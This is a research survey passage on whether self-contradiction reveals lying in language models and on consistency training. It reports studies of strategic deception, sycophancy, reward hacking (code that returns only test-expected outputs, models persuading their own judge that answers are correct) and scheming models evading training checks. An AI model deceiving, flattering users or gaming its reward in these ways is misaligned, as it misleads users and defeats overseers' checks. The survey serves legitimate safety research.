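Farquhar and colleagues tested this on 30 combinations of models and question sets. They scored each method by how often it rated a randomly chosen correct answer as more certain than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing scores 0.5. Semantic entropy scored 0.790. Entropy calculated over exact wordings scored lower, at 0.691, because it also rises when answers differ only in phrasing. A classifier trained on labelled answers scored 0.687.

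Grouping answers by meaning requires judgement, and it sometimes goes wrong. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service answered "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others. The method put these answers in different groups and classified them as a confabulation, although they were compatible and both correct.

Farquhar and colleagues exclude answers that are systematically wrong. A model might repeat a misconception from its training data, lie in pursuit of a reward, or make the same reasoning error every time, and they think each of these needs separate treatment. On their account, then, inconsistent answers to one question are usually evidence against lying, unless the model makes up a different story in each session.

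### Errors that stopped varying

Later work has focused on errors that semantic entropy was not designed to catch. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that semantic entropy scored only 0.58 on the common misconceptions in TruthfulQA.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, collected wrong answers that kept the same meaning across fifteen further samples. With Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, semantic entropy scored 0.88 at detecting errors that varied and 0.46 at detecting errors that didn't. This drop was almost guaranteed, because the researchers had selected the second group for its lack of variation. More worryingly, as models grew larger, the varying errors became much rarer, while the constant ones stayed about as common or increased slightly.

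A second model can help detect constant errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a constant error. When Tan and colleagues added evidence from a second model's activations to a probe for wrong answers, the probe got better at detecting constant errors in all four models they tested.

Reasoning makes wrong answers agree more often. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off. On one set of maths problems, two wrong answers from the smaller model to the same problem matched 38% of the time without reasoning and 51% of the time with it. The rate rose in all ten comparisons across five benchmarks. Reasoning also made errors rarer, but testers should expect newer models to contradict themselves less often even when they are honestly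 mistaken.

### Two groups of writers

Dragonevskiy's example of formal and informal writers shows that a model can contradict itself without ignorance, noise or bad reasoning. The example uses a strong link between style and opinion, but a weak link is enough to cause a contradiction.

Suppose a model learns from 1,000 texts, half of which call a dam safe and half of which deny it. If 300 of the 500 formal texts call the dam safe but only 200 of the 500 informal ones do, a perfect imitator will call it safe with probability 0.6 when writing formally and 0.4 when writing informally.

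If the correlation between style and opinion is ρ, the two probabilities are (1 + ρ)/2 and (1 − ρ)/2, and a bettor's guaranteed profit is ρ, here 0.2. Every writer may have been sincere, and the model has reproduced exactly what they wrote. Training on text rewards a model for its prediction in each context separately, so more data or a larger model won't close the gap between the two probabilities.

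This matters for detecting lies because a tester could easily conclude that the imitator is telling people what they want to hear. People who write formally get answers that match what formal writers tend to believe, and if style is also linked to politics or profession, many of them will get their own opinions back.

Dragonevskiy also measured contradictions across question formats, some in Russian and some in English. Qwen2.5-7B was almost perfectly consistent about capital cities and about who was older than whom. But the typical guaranteed profit from these bets was 0.43 for mountain heights and 0.48 for river lengths, out of a possible 0.5. Dragonevskiy attributes this to the model being unsure of these facts. That may be right, but a smaller model from the same family showed no such inconsistency on either topic, and it is unlikely to have known more geography.

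### Deception as strategic inconsistency

Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), by contrast, treat contradictions as a sign of deception. Their paper, *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, studies whether models deceive when nobody has given them a reason to. In their view, a mistaken model is consistently wrong, while a deceptive one shows in one answer that it knows the truth and says something else in another. They call this "strategic inconsistency".

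The researchers' questions concern who can contact whom. The facts might be that Lucy can contact Brenda, Brenda can contact Brandon, and Anna can contact Alice. Contacts pass along a chain, but only in the stated direction, and any link the facts don't mention doesn't exist. Lucy can't contact Alice, because nothing connects Brandon to Anna. The researchers used invented names, shuffled the facts, and varied the number of people from 3 to 80.

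They calculated two scores.

The intention score is the logarithm of the ratio of the model's accuracy on complete chains, where the correct answer is yes, to its accuracy on chains with one missing link, where the correct answer is no. A model with 90% accuracy on complete chains and 60% on broken ones would score ln(0.9/0.6), or 0.41. A positive score means the model tends to invent links ("fabrication"), and a negative one means it tends to overlook them ("concealment"). To cancel any general preference for the word "yes", the researchers also asked whether one person could *not* contact another, and averaged the results.

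The behaviour score is the probability that the model gets the long question wrong but a shorter follow-up right. The follow-up is asked in the same conversation and covers a shorter stretch of the broken chain that includes the same gap. Wu and colleagues treat the short answer as the model's belief, based on an idea from psychology that people answer simple questions more truthfully because lying takes effort.

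Both scores generally rose as the chains grew longer. Weaker models began to contradict themselves in chains of about five people, and stronger ones in chains of about twenty. With ten people, the behaviour score was 0.62 for GPT-4.1 mini, 0.27 for GPT-4.1 and zero for o4-mini. Across the 16 models, the two scores had a rank correlation above 0.69. Each model also tended to err in the same direction at every length. For example, o3-mini overlooked links, while Gemini 2.5 Pro invented them. The researchers acknowledge that neither score is enough alone, because a systematic mistake could produce a high intention score and guessing could produce a high behaviour score. They argue that high scores on both are strong evidence of deception.

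But a model with no hidden aim could also score highly on both. Suppose it can't follow a chain of 40 people, so it answers "connected" 90% of the time. This guess is reasonable, since even a broken chain of that length has 38 of its 39 links. The model will be right on 90% of complete chains and 10% of broken ones, which gives an intention score of ln 9, or about 2.2. If it can solve the shorter follow-up 90% of the time, its behaviour score will be about 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. Reversing the question doesn't rule out this explanation, because the model favours the answer "connected" rather than the word "yes". The two scores would also rise together as the chains became too long for the model to follow, and Wu and colleagues take this correlation as support for their reading.

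One of their experiments fits this explanation better than theirs. They told two models that the user had a strong intuition that a path existed. The intention score shifted towards inventing links, as expected of a model that tends to agree with the user, but the behaviour score barely moved. If those contradictions came from lying, a reason to lie should have produced more of them, but they depended mainly on the length of the chain.

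The method also has the opposite problem of missing consistent lies. If a model falsely asserts a connection and repeats the lie in the follow-up, its behaviour score is zero. In the researchers' introductory example, a model that always names AMD as the maker of the first commercial microprocessor is hallucinating, while one that names Intel to most people and AMD to a loyal AMD customer is deceiving. A model that knew the answer was Intel but told everybody AMD would count as hallucinating. Researchers could see that it was wrong, because they know the answers to their own puzzles, but from its score they would take it for an honest mistake.

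### Does a model have beliefs to betray?

A lie contradicts what the speaker believes, so these tests assume that a model has beliefs. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, argue that some models do and others don't. On their account, a false belief is defective just because it is false, whereas there is nothing wrong with falsely imagining that you are the head chef of a French restaurant. The internal states of a model that has only learned to predict text do their job if they predict the text well, whether or not they represent the world correctly, so they aren't beliefs. Since the text is full of contradictions, nothing requires the model to avoid them, and it isn't irrational if it contradicts itself.

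Developers then usually train the model further, and this training can reward truthful answers. Hofweber and colleagues think that truth can then become part of what the internal states are for, which makes them candidates for belief. Contradictory beliefs can't all be true, so coherence norms now apply to the model, much as they do to people. (They acknowledge a difficulty here, which is that human raters reward what they believe to be true.)

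They define a model's credence in a claim p, meaning its degree of belief, from the probabilities it gives to possible replies to "Is it the case that p?". If as(p) is the total probability of replies that agree and ds(p) the total for replies that disagree, then

credence in p = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

Suppose that, when asked whether p is true, a model assigns 45% probability to replies such as "yes" and "indeed", 15% to replies such as "no", and 40% to evasions. Leaving out the evasions, its credence in p is 0.45/0.60, or 0.75. The definition doesn't require its credence in not-p to be 0.25, so the model can be incoherent.

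This account can't identify a lie because it infers a model's belief from its answer. A model that always agreed with a falsehood would count as believing it. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that the definition covers "revealed belief" and won't work for models that have learned to lie. A contradiction also doesn't show that a model is irrational, since the model may be faithfully reproducing contradictory training text. To distinguish irrationality from faithful reproduction, Hofweber and colleagues suggest training models from scratch on text whose consistency researchers control.

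In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) prefer to look for beliefs inside the model, partly because the usual way of getting people to reveal their beliefs, paying them for accurate forecasts, doesn't work on something that can't receive money. They ask whether an internal representation is accurate, coherent, uniform across topics, and used by the model in producing its output. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree, so some incoherence weakens the case for calling it a belief but doesn't rule that out.

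Others see contradictions across contexts as evidence that a model has no stable belief to misreport. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7% after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety. The models' tool choices shifted to match their stated beliefs, which suggests a change in belief more than pretence. Stability also depends on the topic. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) scored belief stability in 12 models, and the typical score was 0.88 for the locations of cities but 0.71 for the uses of medicines. A changed answer about a medicine is therefore weaker evidence of dishonesty than a changed answer about a city's location.

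Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested this disagreement experimentally in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They asked each model 16 differently framed questions about the same uncertain fact, such as whether a patient has kidney disease. Some questions asked for a probability, some asked for a decision, and some offered a bet. They inferred a single number from some of the answers, interpreted it as the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the other answers. The predictions ranked cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time for highly capable models, but did much worse for weaker models.

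The sceptics seem right about weaker models, whose contradictions often have no belief behind them, but less right about the strongest. When a capable model's answers all fit one number except in a particular situation, the exception needs explaining. Even then, the number may not be what the model believes, because a consistent liar's answers would also fit one number. Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's estimates change noticeably as it reasons, so it could reach different conclusions in two sessions and report each honestly.

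### Which contradictions should raise suspicion?

Errors caused by noise, ignorance or weak reasoning should not depend on who would benefit from them or who could detect them. A contradiction is therefore better evidence of dishonesty if the model gives a stable answer when nothing is at stake, but changes it in whichever direction the incentives favour. The benchmark by Ren and colleagues partly tests for this pattern by comparing a model's statement under pressure with its answers to neutral questions.

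Errors that all lean in one direction aren't enough to show dishonesty. If twenty contradictions were each equally likely to err towards "safe" or "unsafe", all twenty would err towards "safe" by chance only about once in a million times. But a consistent error can also occur without an obvious motive, as when o3-mini consistently overlooked links in puzzles where it had nothing obvious to gain. The engineer could test for a motive by telling the system in half the sessions that its operator will lose money if the dam closes, and in the other half that the operator will collect insurance if it does. The errors should change direction between the two halves if the system is lying for the operator's benefit, but not if it has a fixed bias.

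She could also vary what the questioner can find out. Suppose half of her messages mention that an inspector will measure cracks in the dam next week, and the system reports a 30% chance of failure in those sessions and 14% in the others. The gap could be honest, because the mention of an inspector is itself some evidence that the dam has problems. For a fairer comparison, she could mention an inspector in every message and vary only whether the system's operator will see the measurements before the engineer does. The wording should otherwise be identical, so that style can't account for any difference.

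Answers that change with the questioner's opinions are harder to interpret than answers that change with her ability to check them. The model that names AMD to a loyal customer might be flattering him, or it might be imitating the sort of text in which loyal customers appear. Imitation could even make answers change with the questioner's ability to check them, since people sometimes lie to those who can't check, and a model could learn the habit from their writing. The engineer would have good reason not to rely on the system in either case.

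## What happens when models are trained to be consistent

Developers can train away contradictions in a model's answers by rewarding the model for agreeing with itself. This method, consistency training, doesn't need labelled correct answers. It could make the model more accurate, since at least one of two contradictory answers is wrong. But the model gets the same reward if it removes the contradiction by changing a correct answer instead of the wrong one.

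### The case for training on consistency

Language models are usually trained by scoring each answer separately. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* that this misses some faults. Suppose a model praises an essay to a user who likes it and criticises the same essay to a user who doesn't. Each reply may look reasonable, and only comparing them reveals the sycophancy.

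They propose scoring groups of answers as well. A function φ gives 0 to a consistent group and −1 to an inconsistent one, and training maximises

ordinary objective + λ × average value of φ,

where λ sets how much consistency counts. The ordinary objective rewards things like helpful or correct answers. Without it, a model could avoid contradicting itself by giving only vague and cautious answers.

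Proponents of consistency training argue that it is practical because judging whether two answers agree is much easier than writing good ones, so existing models can do the judging. They also hope that the training will generalize. Models trained to follow some kinds of instructions learn to follow others, and models trained on some consistency relations might likewise learn to respect relations they weren't trained on.

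The same method can compare what a model says about itself with what it does. In *Self-CTRL* (2026), a model states the rule it follows for a given type of request, and reinforcement learning rewards it if the rule predicts its behaviour. If the stated rule implies a refusal but the model complies, training can fix the mismatch by making the model refuse the request or relax the rule.

A model that tells the truth in a neutral setting but lies under pressure can likewise become consistent either by telling the truth in both settings or by lying in both. If it lies in both, training has removed the contradiction that Ren and colleagues used to identify lies.

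Pres and colleagues accept that consistency doesn't guarantee honesty. They also worry that strong pressure to be consistent could give a model a stable picture of itself and its situation, which would help it anticipate oversight if it had bad aims. Still, they expect consistent models to be easier to oversee on balance, because deception should become harder to sustain as the constraints become more varied, and a model trained to describe itself accurately might report that it intends to deceive. The last point assumes that the training works on a model with a reason to resist it.

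Andrews is more specific about which conditions to enforce. Arbitrage profit would make a convenient training penalty because it needs no labels, changes smoothly with the model's answers, and is zero exactly when they are coherent. Andrews suggests similar penalties for choices. Suppose a model has 10 dollars to spend on fruit. When apples cost 1 dollar and pears cost 2, it buys two apples and four pears. When the prices are swapped, it buys four apples and two pears. Each time, the other basket would have cost only 8 dollars, so no stable preference explains both purchases. The standard index of such violations gives this pair a penalty of 0.2.

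If training drove all these penalties to zero, the model would answer and choose as though it had definite beliefs and goals. Andrews stresses that those beliefs and goals could be terrible, and therefore wants the penalties to supplement other training rather than replace it.

### Repairing one forecaster's answers

Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusts the answers of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, for consistency, which takes less compute than retraining. When asked about a claim, the forecaster writes a related question, such as the claim's negation, and gets the model's probability for each. It then calculates the consistent probabilities that a bettor would trade towards and returns the adjusted probability for the original claim.

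Repairing a model's answer against its answer to a reworded question doesn't guarantee consistency. Suppose the model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a rewording of it, and 0.7 to a rewording of the rewording. Repairing the first answer against the second gives about 0.55, and repairing the second against the third gives about 0.65, so the repaired answers are still 0.1 apart. Repeating the procedure on its own output helps, but each round doubles the number of forecasts needed, to 16 by the fourth.

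Repeated repair reduced violations of the conditions it used, most for negation and least for expected evidence. Repairing for negation and paraphrase together reduced violations of both. But Paleka and colleagues found no reliable improvement on other checks or in accuracy.

This doesn't contradict the theorem of Predd and colleagues, because the theorem guarantees an improvement only over a whole repaired group, and this forecaster returns only one answer from each group. The guaranteed improvement can also be tiny. Changing the probabilities of a claim and its negation from 0.5 and 0.6 to 0.45 and 0.55 reduces their total squared error by only 0.005.

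Because of cost, Paleka and colleagues tested only a few versions of the forecaster, so repairing forecasts against all ten checks might work better. They still concluded that a model trained on consistency could learn to score well on the checks without forecasting any better.

### When agreement is the reward

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model for consistency. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and they rewarded every solution whose final answer matched the most common one. They never gave the model the correct answers. The most common answer is right more often than a single attempt, so at first the reward mostly favoured correct solutions.

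With each of three sets of training problems, the model's accuracy on new competition problems peaked at about double its level before training. With two of the sets, this peak matched the accuracy reached by training with correct answers. With the third, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy rose for 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as the reward jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem.

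Answering "1" to every problem earns the maximum reward because the model agrees with itself 32 times out of 32, while a model that tries to solve hard problems will sometimes disagree with itself. In terms of Lewis's example, the solutions were at first like partly independent witnesses, but training then rewarded the model for making them like witnesses who copy one another.

Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to avoid or delay the collapse. The first was to stop training when accuracy peaked on a small set of problems with known answers, and 1% of the training problems was enough. The second was to train on the original model's most common answers without ever updating them, which kept training stable and worked about as well. The last was to train only on the easiest third of the problems, which they could identify by how often the model gave the same answer.

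In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) rewarded a different kind of agreement, between a model's answer and its own assessment of that answer. After each solution, they asked the model "Is the answer correct?" and gave a higher reward the more probability it assigned to "Yes". A 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school maths problems rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly as fast as when the reward was based on the correct answers.

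With much longer training, the model's accuracy fell sharply while its reward kept rising. It had learned to persuade itself that its solutions were correct by repeating the final answer many times or using phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the judgments of four different models made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse, because the model found phrases that most of them accepted.

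Rentschler and Roberts kept accuracy stable by showing the evaluating model the correct answer in 10% of the training prompts. With 1%, accuracy fell only slightly. But school maths is a favourable case, because correct answers are easy to supply and undisputed.

### Training misaligned models to agree with themselves

The models in those experiments had no particular fault before training began. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, studied models that did. Working at the UK AI Security Institute, they fine-tuned seven open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to make 108 misaligned versions, each with one of four faults:

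- Reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task without doing what it was meant to test, for example by writing code that only returns the outputs the tests expect.
- Emergent misalignment, in which narrow training, here on risky financial advice, makes a model harmful on unrelated topics.
- Sycophancy, here confirming a user's wrong answer to a maths problem.
- Reliance on a spurious correlation, here rating restaurant reviews as positive because they mention "ambiance".

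They then applied seven kinds of consistency training, in 602 runs. In five of them, the faulty model writes its own new training answers. The first of these five keeps the most confident of three answers, the second uses a separate model to choose among answers sampled in different ways, and the third keeps only answers that stay the same when the format changes. In the fourth, the model revises a draft, and in the fifth, it scores its answer.

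The remaining two methods use pairs of prompts that are identical except that one includes a misleading cue, such as the user's mistaken answer. They train the model to respond to the prompt with the cue as it does to the one without, by matching either its outputs or its internal activations across the two prompts.

The table shows how often each fault became less common, so 50% means no overall tendency. The figures in brackets are average percentage-point changes in the rate of misbehaviour. Each cell in the last two columns covers 20 runs.

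| Fault | Fell, all methods | Fell, matching outputs | Fell, matching activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | 95% (−48.5) | 100% (−55.2) |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | 95% (−17.5) | 95% (−17.2) |
| Spurious correlation | 50% | 70% (−13.2) | 30% (+9.5) |
| Sycophancy | 25% | 35% (+10.0) | 10% (+18.8) |

Reward hacking and emergent misalignment mostly fell, but sycophancy usually rose. The five methods that generate training answers had smaller effects. On average, they lowered reward hacking by 9.1 points, emergent misalignment by 1.8 and spurious correlation by 0.3, and raised sycophancy by 4.2, with wide variation between runs.

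The large drops in reward hacking may partly reflect damage to the models, since a model that can no longer do much is also less able to cheat. One table in the paper's appendix gives average MMLU scores of 26% and 28% after the two methods that use pairs of prompts, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and about 52% after the other methods. Other tables in the appendix imply different averages, so the damage is uncertain.

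Sycophancy rose even though earlier researchers had used these same two methods to reduce it. Africa and Mani explain that the earlier work started from ordinary models, whose answers to plain prompts were usually fine. Their own models were already so sycophantic that even their answers to plain prompts were often sycophantic, and training then copied this behavior. Both methods train the model to behave in other settings as it does in a reference setting, so they help only if it behaves well there.

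### Why some faults grew

Some methods generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score, which could be the model's confidence. Africa and Mani prove that this selection increases misalignment if higher-scoring answers are more likely to be misaligned, and reduces it if they are less likely to be. They also prove that the increase is larger when there are more answers to choose from.

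Suppose half of a model's answers are confident and half are hesitant, and 60% of the confident answers are sycophantic but only 20% of the hesitant ones are. A random answer is then sycophantic 40% of the time. If three answers are sampled and the most confident is picked, it comes from the confident half unless all three are hesitant, which happens one time in eight. The picked answer is therefore sycophantic 7/8 × 60% + 1/8 × 20% = 55% of the time. If the 60% and 20% were swapped, picking the most confident answer would lower the rate from 40% to 25%.

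As a test before training, a developer could check whether a model's high-scoring answers are worse than its low-scoring ones. In these experiments, though, the rate of misalignment typically varied by less than 10 points between the lowest and highest scores, too little to explain the large changes after training. Generating only one answer, with nothing to select from, often reduced reward hacking as much as generating sixteen.

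As a control, Africa and Mani had models write the single most likely answer to each prompt and trained them on those answers, without any consistency step. Reward hacking fell in 70% of these runs and emergent misalignment in 80%. Much of the apparent benefit of consistency training therefore probably comes from retraining a model on its own outputs, however those outputs are chosen.

Sycophancy, by contrast, fell by 0.7 points in the control but rose by 4.2 when the model kept its most confident answer and by 7.8 when it revised a draft. Choosing or revising answers therefore seems to have made models more sycophantic, though Africa and Mani report a statistically significant paired difference for only one method. They say a full causal account is still missing.

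Their broader explanation is that consistency training strengthens stable faults and weakens unstable ones. They had 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models generate training answers to the same prompts, and found that the answers diverged about ten times more for reward hacking than for sycophancy. Nearly all the sycophantic answers followed one template of agreement and praise, while the reward hacks took many forms.

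This is plausible, but it explains emergent misalignment poorly. Africa and Mani describe emergent misalignment as coherent and goal-directed, and it decreased in most runs.

The difficulty matters because they didn't test any scheming models, which pursue hidden aims while pretending to cooperate. They expect scheming to be coherent and goal-directed, so that consistency training would tend to strengthen it. That prediction is shaky, since emergent misalignment was described the same way and yet fell. A simpler reason for concern remains, because trainers would find no contradiction to penalise in a scheming model that behaved well throughout training.

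After consistency training, sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in Meta's Llama models that had only learned to predict text, but barely changed (−0.2) in those that had also had the usual training as an assistant. The second result is reassuring, but reward hacking went up in exploratory runs on the largest models. Africa and Mani recommend fixing faults like sycophancy before any consistency training, and repeating safety tests afterwards at the scale where people will use the model.

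### Training against a bettor

In single-author experiments reported in September 2026, Dragonevskiy trained models of up to 7 billion parameters directly on arbitrage profit. Most of the experiments used a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the Qwen2.5 family. Dragonevskiy trained it to answer yes-or-no questions about known facts, with a penalty equal to the profit the best possible bettor could make from inconsistencies in its answers. The bettor could bet on a claim and its negation, or on the same claim in two formats, one Russian and one English.

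The first experiment compared this with training on the facts alone. The second added a calibration term, a Brier penalty with a weight of 0.5 on claims whose truth is known. The chain questions in the table require the model to combine two or more comparisons.

| | Original model | First: facts only | First: facts and bettor | Second: facts only | Second: facts, bettor and calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
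| Profit on negation (median) | 0.237 | 0.331 | 0.003 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Profit across formats (mean) | 0.099 | 0.094 | 0.043 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Correct on new facts | 55% | 86% | 79% | 83% | 85% |
| Correct on chain questions | 72% | 95% | 70% | 94% | 91% |

In the first experiment, the bettor's profit on negation fell about a hundredfold, but two of the four runs collapsed, and their chain answers were no better than guessing. Dragonevskiy found two kinds of collapse. In one, the model gave every claim a probability of about 0.5. In the other, it gave extreme probabilities that were consistent with each other but no longer matched the truth. One of the remaining runs clearly succeeded. It nearly eliminated the bettor's profit on negation and halved it across formats, with no loss of accuracy.

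These runs combined consistency with an ordinary objective, as Pres and colleagues recommend, but half of them still collapsed. With the calibration term, eight of ten runs met Dragonevskiy's standard for stability, and another narrowly missed it. Other changes may have contributed to the improvement. In the second experiment, Dragonevskiy also saved the model every 200 steps and kept the best version, judged partly on known facts, and gave the bettor's profit less weight in the main runs. But four runs with the original weight were also accurate on average.

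A further test used the calibration term without the bettor. This cut the profit on negation from 0.282 to 0.118 but didn't reduce the profit across formats, so the improvement across formats came from the bettor.

Larger models were harder to train. With the same settings, one of four runs on a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed. Changing either setting prevented this, though Dragonevskiy tried each change only twice. Low profit for bettors is also an imperfect measure, because it could mean either good judgement or uniform overconfidence. Bettors could make almost nothing from the original 7-billion-parameter model's answers in a single format, but the model was nearly certain about almost everything, including claims about fictional people and objects.

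### What a pass is worth after training

Suppose that half of all forecasting systems are reliable, and that 90% of the reliable ones and 30% of the unreliable ones pass a set of checks. A pass then raises the probability that a system is reliable from 50% to 75%. Now suppose that developers train every system on those checks until 99% of each kind pass. If the training changes nothing else, a pass leaves the probability at 50%.

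Training may have made some of the systems more reliable, but the checks can no longer show which. A contradiction still proves an error, but contradictions are rarer. Developers can also make a check uninformative without training on it, by trying many versions of a model and releasing the one that passes most often.

Consistency checks are more informative when a model becomes consistent without being rewarded for it. Andrews cites an experiment in which Chandak and colleagues trained a model on the outcomes of forecasting questions. The model then failed Paleka and colleagues' consistency checks less often, though it hadn't been trained on them. This is better evidence that its forecasting improved than the same drop in failures would be for a model trained to pass the checks.

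Testers can also hold back some checks, which works well for catching a model that has learned only the checks it trained on. For instance, the repaired forecaster of Paleka and colleagues would have looked much better on negation, but other checks would have shown that the improvement hadn't spread. Dragonevskiy tried a held-out wording on a second model, Phi-3.5-mini. Training had used the Russian for "it is not the case that", and the new test used "it is false that". The bettor's median profit was 0.0052 with the new wording and less than 0.00001 with the old one, so testing only the old wording would have made the model look more consistent than it was. But the profit from a model trained without the bettor was 0.126, so most of the improvement had carried over.

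If consistency training generalises as Pres and colleagues hope, models will pass checks they were not trained on, whether or not their answers are true. Testers would then learn little more from held-out checks than from the original ones.

Andrews suggests having a second model search for questions that the first will answer inconsistently, as do Paleka and colleagues. Dragonevskiy built a simple version, a small network that divided its stake among four genuine bets and four worthless ones without knowing which were which. It learned to put about 75% of its money on the genuine bets, up from about 50%, and training against it worked nearly as well as training against the perfect bettor. It is harder to stay consistent against such an opponent than on a fixed list of questions. But a model trained against one opponent may have learned to be consistent only on the kinds of questions that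 opponent tends to find, so testers would need to use a different opponent.

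## What must be added before consistency supports a safety claim

A system's answers could stay consistent under any amount of hostile questioning and still be false. Computer scientists have proved that consistency leads to correctness in some settings, but those settings have features that questions about dams and elections mostly lack.

### The linearity test

The best-known example is the linearity test in *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems* (Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld, 1993). Suppose a program f takes a string of ten bits and returns a single bit. The program is linear if f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) for every pair of inputs, where addition works bit by bit and 1 + 1 = 0. The tester picks x and y at random, runs f on x, y and x + y, and checks the equation.

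Bellare, Coppersmith and colleagues, in *Linearity Testing in Characteristic Two*, proved that the failure rate is at least the share of inputs on which the program differs from the nearest linear function. So a program that fails 1% of random checks agrees with some linear function on at least 99% of inputs. The original guarantee covered more kinds of arithmetic but was weaker, showing only that the failure rate is at least two ninths of the share of inputs on which the program differs.

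To prove this for bits, let c be, for each linear function, the share of inputs where the program agrees with it minus the share where it differs. By Fourier analysis, the squares of the c values add up to 1, and their cubes add up to the program's pass rate minus its failure rate. If the nearest linear function differs from the program on a share d of inputs, the largest c is 1 − 2d. Each cube is therefore at most (1 − 2d)c², so the cubes add up to at most 1 − 2d. If the failure rate is e, the cubes add up to 1 − 2e, so 1 − 2e ≤ 1 − 2d and therefore e ≥ d.

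Three questions per check are the fewest that work, because some functions are far from linear even though their answers to any two questions fit a linear function (Moshkovitz, 2016, *Lecture 16*).

The tester can't learn from the test which linear function she has. All 2¹⁰ = 1,024 linear functions pass, including the one that answers 0 to everything. To choose among them she needs anchors, which are questions whose correct answers she knows independently of the program. Ten anchors are enough if none of their inputs is a sum of others, because every remaining input is then a sum of some of those ten.

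Blum and colleagues built an anchor into their method. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) explains it using a program that should return the remainder when x is divided by R. A faulty program that doubles every remainder, and subtracts R when the result is too large, always passes the linearity test. A second test therefore checks that raising the input by one raises the answer by one, with R counted as 0. The faulty program fails this test because its answers rise by two.

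Anchors can fail if the program recognises them. Suppose a program follows the wrong linear function everywhere except on the ten anchors, where it answers correctly. It passes all ten anchor checks, and because it differs from a linear function on at most 10 of 1,024 inputs, it also passes at least 97% of random checks. The tester can catch it with a trick that Blum and colleagues used to correct faulty programs. For each anchor a, she picks a random r, asks for f(a + r) and f(r) instead of f(a), and adds the answers. Each of those inputs is random on its own, so about 98% of the time neither is an anchor. The sum is then the wrong function's value at a, which differs from the known answer for at least one anchor.

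### Cross-examination with something to check against

Interactive proofs, in which provers try to convince a weak verifier, also combine consistency with outside knowledge. Babai, Fortnow and Lund's *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols* begins with a one-prover version.

Suppose the prover claims that h(x, y) = xy + x sums to 4 over the four cases where x and y are each 0 or 1. The true sum is 3. A verifier could easily add up four cases herself, but with a hundred variables there would be 2¹⁰⁰ cases.

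1. She asks for the total over both values of y, as a formula in x. The correct formula is 3x, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. To defend the false total, the prover must give a different formula, such as 4x.
2. The values of 4x at 0 and 1 add up to 4, so the prover passes. She now picks a random number for x, say 7, which commits the prover to a total of 28. The correct figure is 21.
3. She asks for the formula in y when x is 7. The correct one is 7y + 7, but the prover needs values at 0 and 1 that add up to 28, and offers 14y + 7.
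4. The prover passes again. She picks 5 for y, which commits the prover to 77. Then she puts 7 and 5 into h herself and gets 42.

The lying prover passed every consistency check, and the verifier caught the lie only by comparing the last answer with a formula she already had. The consistency checks still mattered because they forced the prover to keep giving false answers until it gave one she could check by computing. The prover escapes only if the false and true formulas agree at a randomly chosen number. Two different straight lines agree at one point at most, so with two numbers each drawn from a million, the chance of escape is at most two in a million.

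A second prover helps when the verifier needs values from a table too large for her to read or compute. She asks the first prover all her questions, then asks the second prover one of them, chosen at random, without revealing the others. If she has 100 questions and the provers' answers would conflict on one, she has a 1% chance of noticing. If this happens in each of 500 rounds, the chance that she never notices a conflict is below 1%.

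Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser, in *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols*, proved that separated provers can convince a verifier of exactly the claims that a table of answers fixed in advance could establish. Separation keeps the provers from changing their story in response to the questions, but the table they share may still be false, so the verifier's own test has to reject false tables.

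Asking a language model each question in a fresh session has a similar effect, but it doesn't supply the final comparison either.

### What could play that part for ordinary questions?

Linearity is useful because two different linear functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a single random anchor exposes a wrong function half the time. But two possible worlds can differ in just one claim and whatever depends on it, so a system that lies only about the dam would answer almost any randomly chosen anchor correctly.

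Each anchor also determines more under linearity. Twenty anchors determine a linear function on about a million inputs, but knowing twenty facts about the world settles only those facts and their consequences, so every further independent claim needs its own anchor.

Physical laws give some narrow subjects a little of this structure. If an AI system reports how much water enters and leaves a reservoir, the difference must match the change in the water level, which the engineer can read off a gauge. A system that exaggerated only the inflow would contradict the gauge. The gauge would not reveal a system that exaggerated both flows by the same amount, so the engineer would also need to measure one of them.

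The closest substitute for the verifier's final comparison is a check that a person can do directly, such as running a piece of code or judging a small step in an argument. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies proofs about computations that consult an oracle, a source of answers that the verifier can query but not look inside. Human judgement could serve as the oracle. The verifier may make far fewer queries than the computation would need, so a few human judgements could support a conclusion that depends on a great many. If those judgements are wrong, the proof ties the answer to mistaken judgements rather than to the truth.

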